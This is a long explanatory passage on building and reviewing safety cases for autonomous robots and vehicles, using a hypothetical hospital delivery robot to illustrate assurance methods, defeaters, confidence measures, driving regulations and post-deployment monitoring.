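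Nobody can test Claim 5 directly, but the engineers can compare hazard lists from two independent teams and watch for unfamiliar near misses. Suppose the hospital has recorded 400 near misses, including 6 that are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind at about 6/400, or 1.5%. It doesn't estimate how dangerous the new kind would be, so the share of 0.2 is a judgement, but writing it down at least stops the engineers from treating the risk as zero.

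### Published methods

Engineers rarely have to design the whole argument themselves, because five published methods offer patterns or guidance. Each method still leaves some of the work to its users.

| Method | What it is for | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACE | Autonomous systems in complex settings | Eight stages of work, from defining the operating context to verification | What "sufficiently safe" means, ethics, groups of collaborating systems, and management in service |
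| AMLAS | Learned components with a specific purpose | Justification of the training data, test data, safety requirements and metrics | Whether the requirements given to the component are right for the whole system |
| BIG argument | AI systems and their wider social effects | Linked arguments about ethics, the whole system and the AI models in it | How to settle a particular trade-off, and what evidence is enough for a general-purpose model |
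| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles | A safety case, independent assessment, and indicators that can reveal false claims | Most of the detailed argument |
| Adelard's templates | Autonomous systems with learned components | Arguments about requirements, hazards, monitors, learned sensors and later changes | The reasoning about the particular system, including many side claims |

SACE would suit the upper part of the hospital's case. For every safety requirement at each level of the design, Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to show that it is met at that level, pass it down to a more detailed level, or do both. This helps stop engineers from overlooking requirements as they move from the whole robot to its parts.

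For learned components, SACE refers engineers to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). If the hospital's robot must detect everyone before they come within 1.87 m, its engineers must justify their choice of training and test images, which should include crouching patients and wheelchair users. Even perfect evidence about the detector would not show that 1.87 m is far enough.

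*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places SACE and AMLAS within an argument that also considers values such as privacy and fairness. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. For example, the cameras that help a hospital robot avoid patients may also film them half dressed, and the hospital would have to justify this trade-off to patients or their representatives. The BIG argument also has a branch for general-purpose models, but the templates for them are still preliminary.

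UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, contains questions for engineers about what they have considered. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) builds on it with a more detailed argument that has three branches: the organisation behaves responsibly, the engineers designed the vehicle to be safe, and the company deals with hazards that emerge in service. Each claim has indicators that could show it to be false. For the hospital's claim about walking speed, an indicator could be the number of people who approach a robot faster than 1.6 m/s.

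Adelard's templates help most with runtime monitors, because one covers a monitor with separate guards for the robot's surroundings, health and behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the templates as scaffolding and expect users to do much of the thinking.

An assurance case can follow a template and still rest on weak or outdated evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI products depend on a model from another company, which may update the model outside the product owner's control. The hospital's case could then contain excellent evidence about a model that its robots no longer use.

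### A published case for a nuclear robot

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. They focus on the hazard of the robot hitting the pond's structure or contents, and offer two ways to control it. From experience of such sites, they expect a collision to expose people to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, which is less than the average person in Britain receives in a year from all sources.

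The simple method surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, a switch cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can estimate how often such a simple device will fail, and it works no matter how badly the AI steers. But it can only stop the robot, even when steering away might be better. If the AI triggers the switches too often, they will wear out or the operators may disable them, so the assurance case still needs a modest claim about the AI.

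The more ambitious method lets the robot steer away from obstacles. It reacts if either its image classifier or a separate sensor, such as a lidar, detects a likely collision. A program with explicit rules, which engineers can check exhaustively, then selects the response. Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible to make a safety claim about the classifier, so they base theirs on the separate sensor and the rules. They are reasonably certain that engineers could use the whiskers now, but the more ambitious method needs better programming languages and verification tools.

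Whiskers would not suit the hospital robots at full speed. At 1.0 m/s, they would have to stick out at least 0.45 m for the robot to stop in time, and they would keep brushing against people. At 0.3 m/s, the robot needs only about 8 cm to stop, so a soft bumper could be enough during a handover. The safety argument is also easier to make for the pond, because nobody walks through it.

Several parts of the published case are placeholders for documents that a real site would have to supply, so the case shows how the argument could work but not that a regulator would accept it.

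### A review procedure

All 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, although one thought that people relied on it too much. A review that only checks the wording and layout will miss most of what matters. The hospital should give the case to people who did not write it and ask them to do four things:

1. *Check the claim's scope.* The reviewers compare Claim 1 with where the robots will go and whom they will meet. If a robot has to cross a lobby that is wet on rainy days to reach the wards, the claim leaves out part of every journey.
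2. *Look for defeaters.* A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The reviewers should search for all three types described below.
3. *Test whether the evidence supports the exact claim.* A touch sensor may detect 499 of 500 firm presses from an engineer's hand and still miss many frail patients who lean on the robot lightly. The reviewers should also check that the tests used the same version of the software as the robots on the wards.
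4. *Ask what result would have changed the conclusion.* If the engineers would have kept Claim 2.3 whatever the simulated collisions showed, the simulations are not evidence for it. The engineers should write down what would count as a failure before they run a test.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the three types of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as two broken hips in 300,000 robot-hours at another hospital with the same robots. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, people in the corridor recordings may have noticed the cameras and slowed down. An *undercutting* defeater shows that a conclusion does not follow. The hospital's fragment has one, because none of its claims establishes that the robot's software matches the controller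 in the proof. The engineers would have to add that claim and find evidence for it.

Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters. One described a team that first searched for them after producing safety cases for several releases of its product. The team found about 25 problems it had missed, and about 12 of these were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that trying to break a case can reveal problems that writing it does not.

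There is no agreed point at which to stop looking for defeaters. Practitioners disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the final case, because readers who don't know the method may take them as signs of weakness. The hospital should keep them so that an engineer who later wants to remove a safeguard knows which problem it solved.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose making the search for defeaters part of writing the case. They also want every step of the argument to be deductive if possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. In many safety cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Dividing the hospital's limit by hazard is deductive only because Claim 5 covers the hazards that nobody has found. If engineers cannot yet close a gap in the reasoning, they can mark it with an unsupported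 claim so that reviewers can see where doubt remains.

They also ask for evidence that can tell a claim apart from its opposite. One measure they describe, which comes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

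Suppose the hospital's robots run for a month, or 30,000 robot-hours, without causing a serious injury. The chance of this is 97% if they meet the limit exactly and 74% if they are ten times as dangerous, so the measure is only 0.13. After ten months without a serious injury, the chances are 74% and 5% respectively, and the measure rises to 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend calculating such figures, because rough judgements of low, medium or high are often enough to expose weak evidence.

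A case meets their standard, which they call *indefeasibility*, when its authors have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can remain if the authors have examined and deliberately accepted them. To look for further doubts, a separate team can write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the hospital, it would argue that the robots will cause more than one serious injury per million robot-hours.

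The standard does not specify how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the standard to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. The paper treats a defeater in the evidence for this claim as a minor doubt about the speed of detection. Whether a doubt is minor depends on the decision being made, and Assurance 2.0 leaves engineers to choose the thresholds. A hospital under pressure to start using its robots might decide that many doubts are minor, so someone who does not benefit from the launch should make that judgement.

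### Putting numbers on confidence

Managers want to know how confident they can be in the top claim, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this from ratings of the individual pieces of evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 of them. Most used either Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which also tracks uncertainty. For nine of the 12, it found examples in which the result was implausible.

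| Change in the inputs | Change in the calculated support for safety |
|---|---|
| The evidence about 1 of 21 hazards goes from good to very bad | 0.80 to 0.77 |
| Analysts then relabel 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence | 0.77 to 0.08 |
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% to 86.4% |

The first two changes use the same Dempster–Shafer method, and the third uses a Bayesian network. The first change is the most worrying for the hospital because, if the hazard with bad evidence were the robot driving away from leaning patients, good evidence about the other 20 hazards would hide the problem.

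Graydon and Holloway could not reproduce worked examples for two of the remaining three methods, and the third's example was not suited to a plausible test. They conclude that nobody has shown these methods to be reliable enough for deciding whether to put a dangerous system into service, though they don't claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong.

Graydon and Holloway also consider several replies that supporters could make. Supporters could say that a method is accurate in most cases and fails only in unusual ones, but showing this would take studies of typical analysts and arguments. They could also say that some number is better than none. Graydon and Holloway answer that an untested number may be worse than an untested opinion because it looks more precise.

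The best evidence for the other side is an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students, which Graydon and Holloway describe. The method's results differed from the students' judgements about as much as each student's repeated judgements differed from one another. But Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to set the method's parameters, and students may not judge arguments as experienced engineers do.

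Bloomfield and Rushby reply by limiting the role of the numbers. Reviewers first check that the reasoning is sound. If every step is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim that rests on evidence. With 21 such claims at 99% each, the result is 81%. If confidence in one of them falls to 5%, the result falls to 4%, so strong evidence for the other claims cannot make up for weak evidence for that one.

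This solves the worst problem in the table, but the inputs are still mostly opinion, and the claims are rarely independent. For example, one faulty position sensor could invalidate several of the hospital's measurements at once. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

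Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 also had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only two had used one on a real system. Some methods need several numbers for every element of the argument, and a large case can have about 500 elements. One practitioner expected a regulator who heard "86% confidence" to ask immediately how anyone had proved it. The only one with a clearly positive opinion had found that experts give more useful judgements when they correct a provisional figure than when they start without one. The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for practitioners in general.

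The hospital should use numbers for things it can count, such as missed detections and hours without an injury. It can also try different confidence figures to see which claims matter most. But it should not approve the robots just because a calculation produces a high score.

### The case against safety cases

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had "missed the key dangers". He considered it essentially a paperwork exercise and wrote that safety cases should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

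Leveson, who developed STPA, similarly objects that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The hospital's engineers might test the touch sensor with firm presses because they expect it to work. Reading a persuasive case can bias regulators in the same way. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

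Defenders reply that confirmation bias is not specific to safety cases. In a 2014 post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from it. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors treat them the same way. These informal observations by experts suggest that abolishing safety cases would not remove the bias, but they do not show that it is harmless.

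In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases because the critics wrongly assume that engineers write them only at the end of development. Although Habli and colleagues work on safety cases themselves, they accept that confirmation bias is a real risk and that the evidence for safety cases is weak, as Sujan and colleagues had found. The main review of that evidence relied on published literature, little of it systematic, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. The three authors add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, because serious accidents are rare and companies seldom share their data.

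They therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with the alternatives. One study could compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first measure how well engineers understood how the software could contribute to an accident, then count safety incidents over five years. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for familiar braking software but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases would be most useful for new kinds of system, such as the hospital's robots. The study would be expensive, and they do not report that anyone has done it.

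The hospital can test its review with much less effort by planting errors in a copy of the case. Suppose it plants ten, such as a brake test from the wrong floor or a missing hazard, and the reviewers find four of them along with eight genuine errors. If they found the same share of the genuine errors, there are about 20 in total and about 12 are still in the case. Planted errors may be easier to find than genuine ones, so the number remaining could well be higher.

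## Approval, monitoring and change after deployment

The hospital's managers can read the assurance case and decide for themselves whether to start using the robots. A company that wants to sell driverless cars usually has to persuade a public authority as well, and authorities have written more detailed rules for these cars than for any other human-aware agent. Much of what they require concerns the years after approval, because a case that was sound when it was signed can be wrong six months later if the software has changed or pedestrians have learned that the cars always yield.

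### The UN driving rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved two texts on automated driving systems with the same technical core. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains how they differ. The UN Regulation, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China, is a template that each country decides whether to write into its own law.

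Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within a defined operating domain, even if they sometimes ask a person to take over. Manufacturers have five main duties, which Inside Global Tech and UN News describe:

- *Safety management.* The company must manage safety over the whole life of the system, and auditors check how it does so.
- *Credible tests.* The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulators and other test environments have to meet strict criteria for credibility.
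- *A safety case.* The company must argue, with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The authority or an assessor reviews the argument and audits the list of driving scenarios behind it.
- *Monitoring in service.* The company must track how the cars perform on the road and report significant safety events.
- *Data recording.* Each car must store safety-relevant data that authorities can examine.

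GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group telling the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A weak safety case could therefore pass if the officials who read it lack the time or skill to find the flaw.

UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the treaty's members a notice on 30 July giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the June vote, but the treaty's procedure does not allow that.

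The official guidance on interpreting the rules is still a draft. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so authorities could be handling applications for about two months without a final version. The drafters have also left some of the hardest questions for future work, and these include remote assistance, software updates and how monitoring should work in practice (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

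### China, the United States and the EU

China helped to draft the UN's global regulation on automated driving, and its own standards go further. They take effect on 1 July 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They cover both robotaxis and cars that need a backup driver, and require the system to be as safe as human drivers. Manufacturers must provide a safe way to switch the system off and tell buyers about its limitations. A car that relies on a backup driver must monitor whether that person is ready to take over. The standards also add a common set of test scenarios to the UN's simulation, track and road tests, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026).

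The United States has no approval step of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate or order a recall afterwards. Those standards assume a human driver, so companies need exemptions for cars without pedals or a steering wheel. Bode (2026), a critic of the system, writes that Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption, while Tesla came under investigation after deploying its Cybercab in Austin without taking part in the exemption process.

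NHTSA now plans a rule about how driverless cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, who wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its car meets them. The agency aims to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. It also sought comments on the UN template. Voting for the template does not commit a country to adopting it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it cannot adopt the template need only give the UN forum its reasons in writing.

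Fixed tests and safety cases fail in different ways. A fixed test holds every company to the same standard, and a company cannot argue its way out of a failure, but the test covers only situations that someone thought to include. Before the Cruise accident, hardly anyone would have written a test in which another car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane and the robotaxi must then stay where it is. A safety case can cover such a situation if its authors search well for hazards, though an authority may not notice if they don't. China's combination of the two therefore looks better than either alone, provided that companies do not train their cars to pass the published scenarios.

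The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its own law. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, and the law's text on EUR-Lex specifies which data they report to the approval authorities once the cars are in use. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after the Regulation is adopted.

### Which rules cover a hospital robot?

None of these driving rules apply to robots in a corridor. Robot makers rely mainly on standards from ISO, the international standards body, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

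| Rule | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | Published in 2025 | Patients and the public. The part for manufacturers also excludes robots on mobile platforms |
| ISO 13482, for personal care robots | Published in 2014, with a revision that extends it to service robots in general | Under the 2014 edition, medical devices, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 km/h |
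| ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively | Draft | Homes, hospitals and public places, because it is for industrial sites |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Road vehicles, and software agents that do not control a machine |

ISO 13482 is the closest match for the supply robots because its 2014 edition covers mobile robots that fetch and carry for people. That edition would not apply if the manufacturer sold them as medical devices.

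A four-wheeled robot stops safely when somebody cuts its power, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto whoever cut the power. The draft standard for balancing robots addresses this problem, which the other standards mostly do not cover. A hospital that bought humanoids could borrow the draft's methods, but the draft is written for workplaces with trained adults, so the hospital would have to work out for itself what happens when a robot falls beside a bed.

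The Machinery Regulation is the only one of the four that manufacturers must follow by law. It requires them to consider the psychological stress a machine may cause people who share its space, so they are partly responsible in law if a robot frightens a patient. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold, as most person detectors do.

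### Watching one assumption

Even full compliance would not keep the hospital's safety case valid, because the case depends on facts about the hospital's own wards. The engineers should link each assumption to a measurement and decide before launch what result would make them act. If they wait for the result, they will decide under pressure from people who want the deliveries to continue.

One assumption is that nobody approaches a robot faster than 1.6 m/s. Suppose recordings made before launch showed that people exceed this speed daily in the main corridors, where staff hurry, but not in the quiet ones. The hospital therefore limits the robots to 0.5 m/s in the main corridors and allows 1.0 m/s in the quiet ones, where 2,000 of the fleet's 4,000 daily encounters happen.

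Ceiling cameras in the quiet corridors measure how fast people approach. If the cameras can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the engineers should count every approach measured above 1.5 m/s.

The safety case allows this assumption to fail in at most 1 of 50,000 encounters. There are 60,000 encounters in the quiet corridors over 30 days, so the hospital should expect at most 1.2 failures on average. Suppose it acts when it counts four or more failures in a 30-day period. If failures are independent and the true rate is at the limit, this will happen by chance in about 3% of periods. If the true rate is five times the limit, it will happen in 85% of periods.

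| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The cameras in a corridor stop working | Limits the robots there to 0.5 m/s until the cameras work again |
| Four fast approaches in 30 days | Limits the robots to 0.5 m/s in all the quiet corridors the same day |
| People approach at over 3 m/s in a corridor where the lower limit applies | Withdraws the robots from that corridor |
| Somebody suffers a serious injury after approaching faster than the case assumes | Withdraws the fleet until investigators know the cause |
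| A quiet ward becomes a children's ward | Keeps the robots out until reviewers approve a new case |

When the agent moves at 0.5 m/s, the usual 1.87 m separation protects people moving at up to 3.1 m/s. The hospital should require as much evidence for a return to full speed as it did at the start, which is 150,000 encounters without a failure, or 75 days of recordings from those corridors.

Failures will not be fully independent. When a patient's heart stops, several nurses may run past the same robot within seconds, causing enough failures to use up the month's allowance. The hospital should count these failures because they are real. It could try to prevent them by connecting the robots to the emergency call system, so that the robots move to the wall and stop before the nurses arrive.

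Four failures in 30 days is also a slow signal. Approaches between 1.4 and 1.6 m/s are harmless under the safety case but far more common. If ten a day is normal and the number doubles, the engineers will notice within a few days and can find out why people are hurrying.

After its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving, according to Claims Journal. Waymo restricted the operating domain instead of withdrawing the fleet. But it acted after the cars had entered the construction zones, whereas a threshold on an assumption is meant to trigger action before anyone is in danger.

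### What an update invalidates

An update invalidates any evidence that depended on the part that changed. That evidence is hard to identify because the agent's parts affect one another and people respond to all of them.

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained planner | Handover trials, near-miss rates, the number of encounters and how people react | The stopping proof and brake tests, if the monitor is unchanged |
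| A new person detector | Missed detections, position errors and reaction time | Brake tests and walking speeds |
| A heavier load | Brake tests, force limits and stopping distance | Tests of how well the detector recognises people |
| A new version of the supplier's language model | Tests of its answers and refusals | Physical limits that the model cannot override |

Reaction time is in the second row because a more accurate detector may take longer to run. If it raises the robot's reaction time from 0.2 s to 0.3 s, the separation distance the robot needs grows from 1.87 m to 2.13 m. The update would then leave the robot too little room to stop for people, even though it recognises them better.

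The hospital cannot repeat every measurement after each update. Collecting 150,000 encounters takes about five weeks, so a manufacturer that updates the detector every month would replace it before the evidence was complete.

The engineers can test a new version of the detector by replaying recorded encounters through it, which takes computing time instead of weeks on the wards. They should withhold some recordings from the developers, who might otherwise tune the detector to them over many updates. Replay does not work for a new planner, because people may react to it differently than they did to the one in the recordings.

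A new planner therefore needs a gradual release. Ten robots could run it for two weeks, a total of 1,400 robot-hours. If, as assumed earlier, the limit on serious injuries corresponds to one near miss per 1,000 hours, the engineers should see one or two near misses. If they see 14, they should go back to the old version. This trial would catch a planner that is much worse, but it is far too short to give direct evidence about serious injuries.

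Under the EU Machinery Regulation, anyone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and calls for new protective measures. A hospital that retrained the planner on its own might therefore have to assess the whole robot.

### Cases that update themselves

Engineers still update most safety cases by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found this work costly and prone to error. Methods for tracing the effects of a change also tend to overestimate them, so engineers redo work that was still valid.

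Their proposal joins the proofs, the monitors and the case in one system. Engineers tag each claim with the assumption behind it, the monitor that checks that assumption and the effort needed to replace the claim's evidence. When a monitor detects a failed assumption, the software reopens the claim. After an update, it sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and the engineers first redo those that matter most for safety or take the least effort. In the hospital, the fourth fast approach would reopen the claim about walking speed. The robots should slow down without waiting for anyone to review the claim.

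The case study is an invented mission for a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A supervisor program slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one. The researchers used one model checker to show, for example, that the supervisor never gets stuck. They used another to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area. They also wrote a plug-in that reruns the second model checker whenever an engineer saves a change to the properties, then rebuilds that part of the assurance case with the new results.

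Only this design-time part exists. The monitors and the sorting of claims after an update are still plans. Engineers add the tags by hand and have to link the first model checker's results by hand too.

An automatic update can also preserve a mistake. One property is supposed to guarantee that the robot *always* switches to its cautious mode when radiation reaches the warning level. The formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is eventually in that mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second would satisfy it. The plug-in would report the result correctly after every change, but the assurance case would still not show that the robot always switches.

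None of the listed properties concerns the radiation dose to a worker who has to retrieve the robot, which is also a gap in the mission. When radiation is critical, the robot halts where it is and ignores its operator until somebody recovers it. If nobody can do that remotely, a worker may have to walk into the radiation to fetch it.

### Reporting accidents and sharing the evidence

Monitors record only what engineers set them up to measure, so the hospital also needs reports from people. A nurse may see a patient flinch and grab a rail, which no robot would log. She is more likely to report it if the form takes a minute and nobody uses it to blame her. Reports may then increase even as the wards become safer, so the hospital should read them as well as count them.

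Reporting rules affect what authorities learn. The UN rules require a report if a car fails to reach a stable stop when it needs one. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not require a report when the car stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users while stopping. These failures resemble what went wrong in the Cruise accident. That collision was reportable anyway, but similar manoeuvres that hurt nobody would be near misses that could give authorities a warning.

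Crash records may not show when a robotaxi has blocked a fire engine. Fire crews know how often this happens, but a reporting system built around collisions does not collect this information from them. In July 2026, Morrison told companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from NACTO, an association of city transport agencies, asked NHTSA to take account of first responders as well as cities.

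Companies also control much of the evidence. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Onboard recordings make such an omission easier to discover if the authority can obtain the recordings themselves rather than rely on the company's summary.

The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposes giving the regulator a summary report because the full safety cases may be impractical to scrutinise. Because the summary's author chooses what to leave out, the regulator should be able to open any part of the full case and pick some parts at random. The MIRA report also proposes using data from service to check the assumptions in the safety cases.

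The public usually sees even less. Companies have fair reasons to protect their designs and the privacy of people on camera, but they can still publish the claim, the assumptions, the thresholds and how often the cars or robots crossed them. The hospital could put the same figures on its website. Its contract with the manufacturer should give it access to the robots' logs, notice before every update and the right to refuse an update until the engineers have checked what it invalidates.
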